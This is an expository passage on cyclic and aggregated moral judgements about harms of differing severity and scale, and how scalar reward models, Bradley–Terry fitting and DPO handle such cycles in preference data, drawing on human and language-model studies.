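Epidemiologists use a large severity scale that is built in a similar way to a reward model. To estimate how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury, the Global Burden of Disease study gives every health state a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The weights from the 1990s came from person trade-off questions.

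In 2012 Joshua Salomon and colleagues published new weights that relied mainly on pairwise comparisons. They surveyed about 30,000 people in five countries and online, asking which of two described people was healthier. They then fitted a scale to the answers using a formula similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

Pairwise answers alone don't show where death belongs on such a scale, so the researchers anchored the scale with questions about numbers of people, such as whether preventing 1,000 rapid deaths does more good than preventing a lifelong illness in a larger group. They updated the weights in 2015 with surveys from four more countries.

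The main consistency check compared each survey's results with the pooled results. The correlation was 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. People in very different places therefore seem to order health conditions in much the same way. However, populations that agree with one another can still have cyclic majorities, and the fitted scale can't reveal a cycle because it puts the conditions in a single order whatever the answers were.

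The pairwise questions also compare one person with another. They can show that a broken leg is worse than a headache, but not whether 10,000 broken legs are worse than a million cases of flu. Anyone who multiplies a disability weight by the number of patients assumes full aggregation.

### Choices that do form a ranking

Other experiments find much more consistency, though none varies severity and number together. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a dilemma in which one country can end a war sooner by bombing civilians, which saves a larger number of soldiers. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in each of 21 scenarios, which involved millions of lives and differed in how many soldiers were saved per civilian killed. They went through all 21 twice, with a change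 in whether the civilians supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues checked the choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard test in economics. Choosing one outcome when another was available counts as evidence that the participant thought the chosen one at least as right. A violation occurs when a chain of such choices implies that one outcome is better than another and a further choice implies the reverse. Depending on the version of the dilemma, between 71% and 78% of participants had no violations. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations.

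Some of that consistency is automatic, because a participant who spares every civilian in every scenario can't violate the axiom, and neither can one who always minimises total deaths. But among those who chose compromises in the baseline version, 59% also had no violations, so large numbers alone don't seem to make moral judgements circular. Every harm in the dilemma was a death, so participants never had to compare a severe harm to a few people with a milder harm to more.

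*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) tested transitivity more directly, in 28 people. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which later adapted the design for language models, participants repeatedly chose which of two short scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Most people ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad.

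All 28 people's choices were compatible with a single transitive ranking plus some noise, and also with a random utility model, in which a person draws on several transitive rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that moral opinions are more orderly than they appear.

That is the best direct evidence that people's moral judgements can be transitive, but it has little bearing on the ladder. Participants compared kinds of wrongdoing and, as Wasson and colleagues describe the design, never weighed a grave harm to a few people against a mild harm to many. The seven principles also don't form a spectrum on which each item is only slightly milder than the last, and it is on such spectrums that philosophers expect transitivity to fail.

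The participants weren't firm in their rankings. The model with a single ranking fitted poorly when Regenwetter and colleagues allowed only a low rate of error, and their statistical comparison favoured the version in which each person's preferences are uncertain.

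## Noise, disagreement and cyclic judgement in one person

People sometimes answer the same hard question differently the second time, so a cycle in one person's answers may be just a slip. An annotator who firmly believes in full aggregation might still slip on one comparison in ten. About once in fifteen attempts, this annotator would answer the ladder's four steps as intended and slip on the last comparison, matching the majority answer on all five.

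Pooled data can contain a cycle because annotators share a consistent view but make mistakes, because they hold consistent views that differ, or because some of them hold cyclic views. A developer needs to know which it is. Collecting more answers averages out mistakes but does not resolve disagreement, which requires a decision about whose view should count. If an individual holds cyclic views, no scalar reward can match all of that person's judgements.

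### Transitivity when answers vary

Transitivity is defined for fixed judgements. Psychologists use probabilities to apply it to answers that vary. Let P(xy) be the probability that an annotator judges x worse than y. The annotator has to pick one, so P(yx) = 1 − P(xy).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(xy) ≥ ½ and P(yz) ≥ ½, then P(xz) ≥ ½, meaning that the majority choices don't form a cycle. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, point out that this condition holds exactly when some set of scores agrees with every majority. The condition is usually explained by imagining a person who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on any given pair.

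In the random utility model, by contrast, a person has several transitive rankings, draws one at random for each question, and follows it without error. P(xy) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x as worse than y. The same mathematics applies to a pool of annotators who each have one ranking.

The random utility model implies the triangle condition:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

Suppose 90% of the rankings put x as worse than y, and 90% put y as worse than z. At most 20% of the rankings can lack one of these judgements, so at least 80% have both. Each ranking is transitive, so those 80% must also put x as worse than z, and P(xz) is at least 0.8. According to Song and colleagues, a set of up to five items fits the model whenever every triple passes this test, so the model requires only the triangle conditions for the ladder.

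An example shows that answers can satisfy either requirement and fail the other.

| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Weak stochastic transitivity | P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Holds | 1.2 | Fails |
| ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | Fails | 1 | Holds |

The first row could come from someone with a single ranking who finds x and z unusually hard to compare, but no mixture of rankings could produce it. The second row has a majority cycle, since z is judged worse than x in two thirds of answers, yet a mixture of rankings could produce it exactly.

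### Three consistent annotators

Three annotators with familiar moral views can produce the second row when they compare A (one death), B (100 lost legs) and E (100 million headaches).

| Annotator's view | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all harms | E | B | A |
| Holds limited aggregation | B | A | E |
| Puts death first, then adds up the rest | A | E | B |

The first and third annotators say E is worse than B, the first and second say B is worse than A, and the second and third say A is worse than E. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, as with the fire, the leak and the theft.

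The second annotator is consistent only because the table leaves out the two middle rungs. This person ranks headaches last, as too mild to count against either a death or a lost leg. On the full ladder, they would give all five majority answers. A test on a few widely spaced harms can therefore miss a cyclic view that shows up when the steps are smaller.

### The n − 1 rule

Disagreement alone can explain a cycle of n judgements only if their probabilities add up to at most n − 1. A transitive ranking can include at most n − 1 of the judgements. If the answers come from a mixture of rankings, the probability of each judgement is an average over those rankings, so the sum of the probabilities has the same limit. With three items, this is the triangle condition again, since P(zx) = 1 − P(xz).

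For the three annotators, the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 2. This is the limit for three judgements, and disagreement between consistent annotators explains it. On the ladder, four judgements have 80% support and the fifth has 90%, so the sum is 4 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 4.1. This exceeds the limit of 4 for five judgements, so no mixture of consistent annotators could give those percentages.

The margin is narrow, though. Annotators might fall into five equally large groups. One group adds up all harms. Each of the others believes that no number of harms below a certain severity can outweigh a harm above it, and they place this threshold just below death, the lost leg, the broken leg and flu respectively. Each group rejects exactly one of the five judgements. The group that adds up all harms rejects "A is worse than E", the group with a threshold just below death rejects "B is worse than A", and so on. Every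 judgement then has 80% support, and the five shares sum to exactly 4. The data would show a cycle with five large majorities even though no annotator had a cyclic view.

The amount by which the sum exceeds the limit also gives a minimum for the share of annotators who hold cyclic views. A consistent annotator adds at most 4 to the total and a fully cyclic one adds 5, so an average of 4.1 means that at least 10% of the annotators hold the whole cycle. The share could be much higher, because the same percentages are compatible with over three quarters of them holding it.

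### Mistakes, changing contexts and small samples

A sum of 4.1 could easily be due to sampling error. With 100 independent answers to each of the five questions, the standard error of the sum is about 0.085, so the excess of 0.1 over 4 is little more than one standard error. With roughly 300 answers per question, the same excess would be two standard errors.

Random slips are a less promising explanation. If annotators are equally likely to slip whichever answer they intend, slips pull every percentage towards 50%. All five of the ladder's percentages are above 50%, so slips would have made their sum smaller. With a slip rate of 10%, the intended answers would be 87.5% at each of the four steps and 100% for the last comparison, which adds up to 4.5, so at least half of the annotators would hold the cycle. This argument works only because the majorities themselves form a cycle. The majorities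 in the first row of the earlier table don't, and errors on a single difficult pair are enough to break the triangle condition there.

Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out. For example, some annotators might not grasp the difference between a million and 100 million, which would affect some comparisons more than others and always in the same direction.

The rule also assumes that the same mixture of rankings lies behind every question. If one team of annotators compares the neighbouring harms and another compares the death with the headaches, the sum combines two different mixtures and can exceed 4 even though everyone is consistent. The wording or order of the questions could have a similar effect within one team. For instance, a run of questions about large numbers of patients might incline people to add up the harms, while a question that begins with a death might incline them to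 judge differently. Whether such a person is inconsistent depends partly on the definition. They have a ranking each time they are asked, but the ranking changes, and their recorded answers are as cyclic as those of someone who accepts the whole cycle on reflection.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because annotators with opposite cycles can cancel each other out. If half of the annotators had the ladder's cycle and half had the reverse, every question would split 50–50, and the pooled answers would satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle condition.

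Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's moral choices over 12 sets of comparisons, and four of the five models then passed both tests. Gemini, one of those four, had failed the random utility test on each of the 12 sets. Its averaged answers looked like a stable moral ranking that it had not shown in any single set.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Psychologists have studied this problem with gambles instead of harms. In a 1969 study, Amos Tversky had people choose between gambles that traded the chance of winning against the size of the prize, and he concluded that some people had cyclic preferences. A later paper, *Risky decision making*, reports that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his data, and that recent attempts to replicate the study did not find the pattern he reported. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober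 argue that any claim of cyclic preferences in individuals requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that such evidence was still missing.

The clearest example of how much the method matters is a reanalysis by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. In the original experiment, 30 people chose between five gambles. Each person saw each of the ten pairs 20 times and so made 200 choices. The experimenters scored everyone on an index of intransitivity they had devised themselves and classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead compared how well different models fitted each person's choices. A model that allows cycles best described only seven people. A transitive model best described fourteen (weak stochastic transitivity for eight and the random utility model for six), and the evidence for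 the remaining nine was too weak to tell.

The index and the models sometimes gave opposite results. One participant scored 0.42, well above the cut-off of 0.3, yet the reanalysis strongly favoured a mixture of transitive rankings. Another barely reached the cut-off, but the reanalysis found very strong evidence against both transitive models.

Four of the seven were best described by a mixture of rules under which a person compares the options on one feature and moves to the next only if the options are too close on the first. These rules are much like the grading rule that reproduced the ladder's cycle. So a few people seem to choose between gambles in a way that would give cyclic answers if they applied it to harms. But these choices were about winning money, and it is a guess that the same people would judge deaths and headaches this way.

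Changing answers to the same question are poor evidence, on their own, that a person's preferences are cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that people with damage to one part of the frontal lobes often changed their choices, but their preferences were still transitive. The study tested whether choices among five items at a time, with 15 choices for each pair, met the triangle condition.

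### How often majorities form cycles

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, a majority cycle is called a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues ask how likely such a cycle is in the data for a reward model in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). They assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses to a prompt, so any cycle must come from disagreement between annotators.

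With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all the ways to divide annotators among these rankings produce a cycle. The risk rises with the number of responses. For a fixed panel of at least three annotators and n responses, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As n grows, this approaches 1 very quickly.

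The simplest version assumes that each annotator picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three such annotators have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle over any three responses. If 300 responses are split into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is about 0.3%.

Annotators don't rank responses at random, so the second version of the theorem gives each response a weight. Each annotator draws a first choice, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then draws a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the others.

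In this version, a scalar reward describes the whole population perfectly. If two responses have weights v and w, an annotator ranks the first above the second with probability v/(v + w), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. The cycles appear only because a small panel doesn't always vote as the population would, so for a fixed set of responses with different weights, hiring more annotators would make the cycles disappear. The cycle among the three moral views would persist in a large population divided equally among them, because the majorities would stay at two thirds no matter how many people answered.

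The theorem also doesn't show where the cycles occur. In a large set of responses, they could easily occur among near-equivalent paragraphs, whose order hardly matters, rather than in comparisons of deaths with headaches.

They also show that if the data include every pair and there are no ties, any cycle of more than three items implies a cycle among some three of them. A tester with such data therefore only needs to check triples. The two-rung version of limited aggregation produces a three-item cycle, in which the broken legs are worse than the death, the death is worse than the headaches, and the headaches are worse than the broken legs.

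### Disagreement without a cycle

A reward model may contradict a majority for reasons unrelated to cycles. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) observe that fitting scores by maximum likelihood makes most sense if people are making noisy estimates of one truth. They argue that people can legitimately disagree about values, and they use two requirements to examine whether the standard method treats such disagreement reasonably. First, if every voter ranks one response above another, the reward model should too. Second, if the majorities form a ranking that the model can represent, the model should return that ranking.

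For reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, the standard method fails both. In the proof, two groups of voters have nearly opposite rankings of six responses, but everyone prefers one response to a close variant of it. The fitted model can still score the variant higher because it has only a few weights to adjust, and the weights that best fit the large disagreement between the groups also determine the order of this pair. This happens even though neither the individual rankings nor the majority preferences are cyclic.

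Real reward models usually also learn their features during training, which makes them more flexible than the models the proof covers. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Bradley–Terry method, with no restriction on the scores, respected unanimous preferences. The second requirement doesn't apply to the ladder anyway, because it applies only when the majority preferences form a ranking.

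### One answer per pair

The usual ways of collecting preference data discard the information that would distinguish a slip, a disagreement and a cyclic view. Suppose a developer asks each annotator to compare every pair on the ladder once. *Extracting preference relations from data* describes the result as a complete record of choices in which every pair has exactly one winner. If one annotator's record contains the cycle, it could reflect a settled view or an accident, which would happen to a full aggregator one time in fifteen.

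Asking the same question repeatedly would distinguish a full aggregator who sometimes slips from someone who holds the cyclic view. If each were asked 20 times whether one death or 100 million headaches is worse, and each slipped 10% of the time, the full aggregator would pick the death about twice and the person with the cyclic view about 18 times. But the annotators would have to think afresh each time, and the question is hard to forget.

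Most annotators don't see all the pairs, so the developer knows only what percentage of answers favoured each side. The three consistent annotators gave two-thirds majorities for all three judgements. A pool in which everyone has the same cyclic preferences, but answers against them a third of the time, would give the same majorities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports a more general result by Qin and colleagues, that it is impossible to identify the types of annotator in a pool from pairwise answers alone. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

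Collecting rankings would help a developer see disagreement, but it would hide any cyclic views, because a person who sorts responses into a list can't record a cycle.

Often only one annotator judges each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, take this to be normal practice because a second annotator would double the cost. They cite a procedure in which annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. In their view, an annotator's comparisons need not form a strict ranking, so they allow for cycles within one person's judgements as well as between people. Three judgements that form a cycle look the same in the data whether they come from one annotator or three.

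Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair, and the labels happen to form a ranking, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model recovers that ranking. But with one label per pair, the n − 1 rule is useless, because every proportion is 0 or 1. Any cycle of n judgements then adds up to n, and a careless slip produces the same proportion as a firm conviction.

A developer who pays for several answers to each comparison can still lose the information about disagreement by keeping only the majority label. Xiao and colleagues recommend training on majority labels when several people judge each pair, because the scores then follow the number of majority contests that each response wins. However, majority labels are a bad way to diagnose whether a cycle comes from disagreement or from one person's judgement. The three consistent annotators had a sum of 2, which disagreement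 explains, but their majority labels have a sum of 3, the same as the answers of one person who is certain of the whole cycle.

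## When a scalar reward rules out cycles and when it does not

Suppose a model gives each of n texts a single score, rᵢ for text i, and calls text i worse than text j whenever rᵢ < rⱼ. No set of scores can then reproduce the cycle in the ladder's five majority answers, or any other cycle, however the developer trained the model.

1. If the model judged text 1 worse than text 2, text 2 worse than text 3, and so on until text n worse than text 1, then all the differences r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃, …, rₙ − r₁ would be negative.
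2. Every score appears in that list twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences add up to zero.
3. Negative numbers can't add up to zero, so the model can't make all n judgements.

This proof covers many designs, including reward models that score several qualities separately and then combine the scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models still assume transitivity because they base the final decision on a single number. A model that scored severity and the number of people affected separately, then added the scores with fixed weights, couldn't produce the ladder's cycle either. The proof doesn't cover models that read both responses together, such as PairRM.

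It also assumes that the verdict comes from comparing the scores. If software drew each verdict at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, three texts with equal scores would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers train the language model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, usually called DPO. It still involves an implicit reward, which comes from the language model's own probabilities.

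RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the language model as it was before this training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability in the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal solution as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

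where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that difference. DPO therefore uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score in the ordinary loss. This implicit reward is one number per response to a given prompt, so the proof applies to it unchanged.

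The implicit reward depends on how much training changed a response's probability, not on how often the model gives that response. Suppose training raises the probability of the response that leads to A (one death) from 1% to 2%, and lowers that of the response that leads to E (100 million headaches) from 30% to 24%. The response that leads to A now has the higher implicit reward, because its probability doubled while the other's fell by a fifth. But the model still gives the response that leads to E twelve times as often. Ranking the responses by implicit reward therefore gives a different order from ranking them by probability, although neither ranking can contain a cycle.

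### What has to stay fixed

The proof rules out a cycle among harms only if the harms themselves are the scored items. All the responses must answer the same prompt, each harm must have one fixed wording, and the model must always give the same text the same score. The five plans on the ladder meet these conditions if someone submits them as five responses to one prompt. However, a model that writes out randomly varying reasoning before scoring may give the same text different scores.

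### Separate prompts

People more often ask questions such as "Which is worse, one death or 10,000 broken legs?" The prompt then contains the harms, and the responses are verdicts. Here are invented scores for three such questions about A (the death), C (the broken legs) and E (the headaches). A high score now means a good answer, not a mild harm.

| Prompt | Scores of the two verdicts | Higher-scoring verdict |
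|---|---|---|
| Which is worse, A or C? | "A": 0.2, "C": 1.6 | C is worse than A |
| Which is worse, C or E? | "C": 0.4, "E": 1.8 | E is worse than C |
| Which is worse, E or A? | "E": −0.5, "A": 1.7 | A is worse than E |

The verdicts form a cycle even though the model gives each pair of prompt and response a single score. The second step of the proof fails because the verdict "C" scores 1.6 under one prompt and 0.4 under another, so the two scores do not cancel. The gaps of 1.4, 1.4 and 2.2 correspond to majorities of about 80%, 80% and 90%. A scalar reward model can therefore fit cyclic data of this kind exactly.

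Training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts either. Developers commonly compare only responses to the same prompt, as Sun and colleagues note, so the loss contains only differences of the form r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Adding 5 to both scores in the first row would leave every difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The comparisons thus determine r(x, y) only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer can't tell which of two harms the model treats as worse by comparing scores from different prompts.

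Fixing these constants wouldn't remove the cycle, because the cycle comes from the differences within each row. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and propose comparing responses to different prompts as well. This would put all six verdicts on one scale, but the six scores in the table already have a consistent order, from 1.8 down to −0.5, and the cycle still occurs.

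A reward model might still learn to answer such questions consistently, for example by estimating how bad each harm is and giving the higher score to the verdict that names the worse one. But its design doesn't require this. A network that reads both harms in the prompt could equally learn the rule from the ladder that puts severity first only when the grades are far apart. "A or C?" and "C or A?" are also different prompts, so reversing the order can change which harm the model scores as worse.

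The same freedom would help a developer who accepts Voorhoeve's defence of limited aggregation, because a reward model whose prompt lists the available options can score the headaches differently when the alternative is a death.

### The same harm in other words

A cycle can also arise under a single prompt if the wording changes between comparisons, because the model scores texts, not outcomes. Suppose it gives these scores to four responses, with lower scores for worse harms:

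| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "One person will die." | 0.6 |
| "Ten thousand people will each break a leg." | 0.2 |
| "A hundred million people will have a headache for an hour." | −0.1 |
| "One person will lose their life." | −0.4 |

The four texts have a consistent order, but the first and last describe the same death in different words, which is enough to create a cycle among the three harms. If someone uses the first text to compare the death with the broken legs and the last to compare it with the headaches, the broken legs come out worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches.

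Whether rewording can produce a cycle depends on how far it moves the scores compared with the gaps between harms. Suppose every wording of a harm scores within δ of some central value. If the central values of every two harms are more than 2δ apart, rewording can't change the result of any comparison, so the results can't form a cycle. A ladder of harms with many small steps is more vulnerable to cycles than one with a few large steps, because neighbouring harms are likely to have similar scores.

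### How far paraphrases move the scores

Paraphrasing often changes which of two responses a reward model prefers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took an existing benchmark of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, used a language model to paraphrase all three texts, and measured how often reward models still preferred the better response. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, fell from 91% to 75%, and the larger InternLM2-20B fell from 88% to 80%. Skywork's 16-point drop means that its preference flipped on at least 16% of the pairs, and possibly on more, since some flips will have corrected wrong preferences.

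A few of the flips may be justified, because automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. But accuracy understates how much the scores move. Some of the other changes they tried, which ranged from typos to extra punctuation, barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

They also trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On the safety questions, which test whether a model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate, paraphrasing then lowered accuracy by 3.9 points instead of 11.8. But accuracy on the original safety questions fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and the penalty barely helped with the harder chat questions. This kind of training can reduce δ, but it doesn't guarantee that δ is small enough.

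Implicit rewards seem to be more sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The ordinary reward models were usually more robust when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. Their explanation is that an ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two paraphrases. The implicit reward depends more on the specific words, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. A DPO model is therefore as safe from cycles as any other scalar model while the texts stay fixed, but probably less safe once someone rewords them.

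Rewording the prompt alone can change a ranking too. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had reward models rank four responses in different styles to a prompt written to suit one of them, and phrased each prompt in three ways. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model with the highest pairwise accuracy, all three phrasings produced the same ranking in only 58% of cases. Even swapping the two worst responses counted as a failure, and a model that ranked at random would pass about once in 576 attempts. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that Zhou and Li asked to write out the whole ranking, passed 16% of the time, although its pairwise accuracy was almost the same.

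The most recent measurements come from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models a recording of a robot at work and asked them to score its progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. They changed only the description of the goal, and used three language models to filter out paraphrases that altered its meaning. When the rewording turned an action into a desired end state, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5) in 61% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16% of cases, and two smaller models trained specifically as robot reward models did so in 9% and 11%. Larger models were not reliably more stable.

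Specialised training seems to help, but even the specialised models gave conflicting verdicts on roughly one recording in ten. These percentages count a recording if any two of its paraphrases received conflicting verdicts, so the chance that a single rewording flips the verdict is lower, at about 4% for both specialised models.

None of the four studies varied the severity of a harm or the number of people affected, and none looked for cycles. Zhou and Li's safety prompts sound dangerous but aren't, and the responses to them differ in style. The results make it likely that rewording would sometimes reverse a reward model's judgement of two harms with similar scores. They are much weaker evidence about a death and 100 million headaches, whose scores might be far apart.

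### Ranking responses, giving advice and acting

The proof is most useful for best-of-n sampling, which means choosing among several responses to one prompt. Wu and colleagues ran it with 64 responses per prompt. The order of the comparisons makes no difference, and removing a losing response can't change the winner. An official who puts all five of the ladder's plans to such a system in one prompt won't face the kind of dead end that worries Voorhoeve, although the winner might still have come first because of a phrase that happened to raise its score.

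If the official instead asks about one change of plan at a time, each question is a new prompt, and the proof does not rule out a cycle. An assistant that gives the highest-scoring answer to each question could recommend all five changes and bring the official back to the headaches. If different people each asked about a different pair, the advice they received could also form a cycle, though each person would see only one part of it.

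A language model trained against a reward model answers from its own probabilities, so its choices can be cyclic even if the reward model's are not. In the ideal solution, the trained model's log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose a reward model ranks E as worse than C, C as worse than A, and E as worse than A. Suppose also that the reference model has no leaning on the first two comparisons but, when asked whether A or E is worse, answers "A" with 88% probability, which is a log-odds of 2. If the reward for answering "E" is 0.5 higher and β is also 0.5, training shifts the log-odds towards "E" by only 1, so the trained model still answers "A" 73% of the time. It follows the reward on the other two comparisons, so its most likely answers form a cycle in which E is worse than C, C is worse than A, and A is worse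 than E.

With β at 0.2, the shift would be 2.5, enough to change the answer to "E" and remove the cycle. But the penalty also keeps the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so weakening the penalty to get more consistent answers also weakens that protection.

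## Which judgements a reward model overrides when its data are cyclic

When an official enters the ladder's five plans in one prompt, a scalar reward model ranks them, so it has to contradict at least one of the five majorities. The Bradley–Terry loss does not require the model to contradict the weakest majority, or to contradict as few as possible. Which majorities it contradicts depends heavily on how often the annotators answered each question.

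### The same answers, three rankings

Suppose the developer uses maximum likelihood to fit a separate, unconstrained score for each of the five harms. The annotators' percentages stay fixed, and only the mix of questions changes.

In the "cycle only" mix, annotators answer the ladder's five questions equally often. In the "mostly steps" mix, they answer each question about neighbouring harms ten times as often as the question about the death and the headaches. In the "all pairs" mix, they compare every pair of harms equally often. This adds the five pairs missing from the ladder, such as the death and the broken legs, and for each of these pairs 80% of annotators call the milder, more widespread harm worse.

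| | Annotators | Cycle only | Mostly steps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (lost legs) worse than A (death) | 80% | 48% | 71% | 48% |
| C (broken legs) worse than B | 80% | 48% | 71% | 62% |
| D (flu) worse than C | 80% | 48% | 71% | 62% |
| E (headaches) worse than D | 80% | 48% | 71% | 48% |
| A worse than E | 90% | 58% | 3% | 30% |
| Worst harm | – | A | E | D |
| Least bad harm | – | E | A | B |
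| Answers that agree with the ranking | – | 34% | 78% | 61% |

If the official's software picks the plan with the highest score, it picks the headaches in the cycle-only mix, the death in the mostly-steps mix, and the hundred lost legs in the all-pairs mix. The annotators gave the same answers to the ladder's five questions in all three mixes.

The strangest result comes from the model trained only on the cycle, which reverses four majorities of 80% and keeps only the one of 90%. Its ranking agrees with 34% of the answers it was trained on, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. A ranking that reversed only one of the four 80% majorities would agree with 70%.

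This happens because the loss depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, not on whether the order is correct. The model would have to score the headaches 5.5 below the death to reproduce the four steps, and 2.2 above it to reproduce the direct comparison. It scores them 0.3 above, which is nearly a tie, and the loss would be about the same if they were slightly below. But software that picks the best of several responses uses only the order of the scores, so even this small difference determines its choice.

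### The tipping point

The Bradley–Terry loss weights each pair by how often annotators compare it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for any set of comparisons. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the scores, the loss is a weighted average over pairs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the percentage of annotators' choices that favour one option and the percentage the model predicts. This divergence is zero when the two percentages match and grows quickly when the model is confidently wrong.

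This is enough to work out exactly when the ranking flips for the ladder. Suppose one pair has n answers, a share p of them agree with the cyclic judgement, and the model gives that judgement probability q. If training slightly widens the score gap in the judgement's favour, the log-likelihood rises at the rate n(p − q).

In the cycle-only and mostly-steps mixes, each harm appears in exactly two pairs. For example, lowering the score of the lost legs improves the model's fit to the judgement that they are worse than the death, but worsens its fit to the judgement that the broken legs are worse than the lost legs. These two effects cancel at the best fit. The same is true for every harm, so n(p − q) must be equal for all five judgements.

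The model's shortfall on a judgement is therefore inversely proportional to how often annotators made it. In the cycle-only mix, the model falls 32 percentage points short on every judgement. In the mostly-steps mix, it falls about 9 points short on each step and 87 points short on the judgement between the death and the headaches.

Now write N for the number of answers to each step and M for the number of answers to the direct comparison. The four steps have the same N and the same 80%, so they get equal score gaps. If the headaches come out worst, the model gives each step more than ½ and the direct judgement less than ½, and so

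N(0.8 − 0.5) > N(0.8 − q_step) = M(0.9 − q_direct) > M(0.9 − 0.5)

This requires 0.3N > 0.4M. If the death comes out worst, every inequality reverses. The ranking flips when N is four thirds of M.

The model follows the direct comparison if its lead in votes is larger than the lead at each step, and follows the steps if it is smaller. With 400 answers to each step and 300 to the direct comparison, the vote is 320 to 80 at each step and 270 to 30 in the direct comparison. Both leads are 240, so the model gives all five harms the same score. One more batch of answers of either kind breaks the tie. If annotators answer each step twice as often as the direct question, the model assigns a probability of only 37% to the death being worse than the headaches.

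The condition doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a ladder of twenty harms with the same majorities would flip at the same point.

When the data are cyclic, this ratio determines whether the model gives a higher score to letting one person die or to letting 100 million people have a headache. Nobody setting up a data collection would normally think of it as a moral decision. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would only make the same ranking more certain.

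Real safety data may be closer to the mostly-steps mix, since two responses to the same prompt will often involve similar harms. If so, and if annotators answer as they do on the ladder, reward models would tend to rank enough headaches as worse than a death, though nobody chose that ranking. This is a guess, because it is unclear how common each kind of pair is.

### Average win rates

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a result that explains the all-pairs ranking. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against all the others. Here a harm "wins" when an annotator calls it worse.

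| Harm | Average share of answers that call it worse |
|---|---|
| D (flu) | 65% |
| E (headaches) | 62.5% |
| C (broken legs) | 50% |
| A (death) | 37.5% |
| B (lost legs) | 35% |

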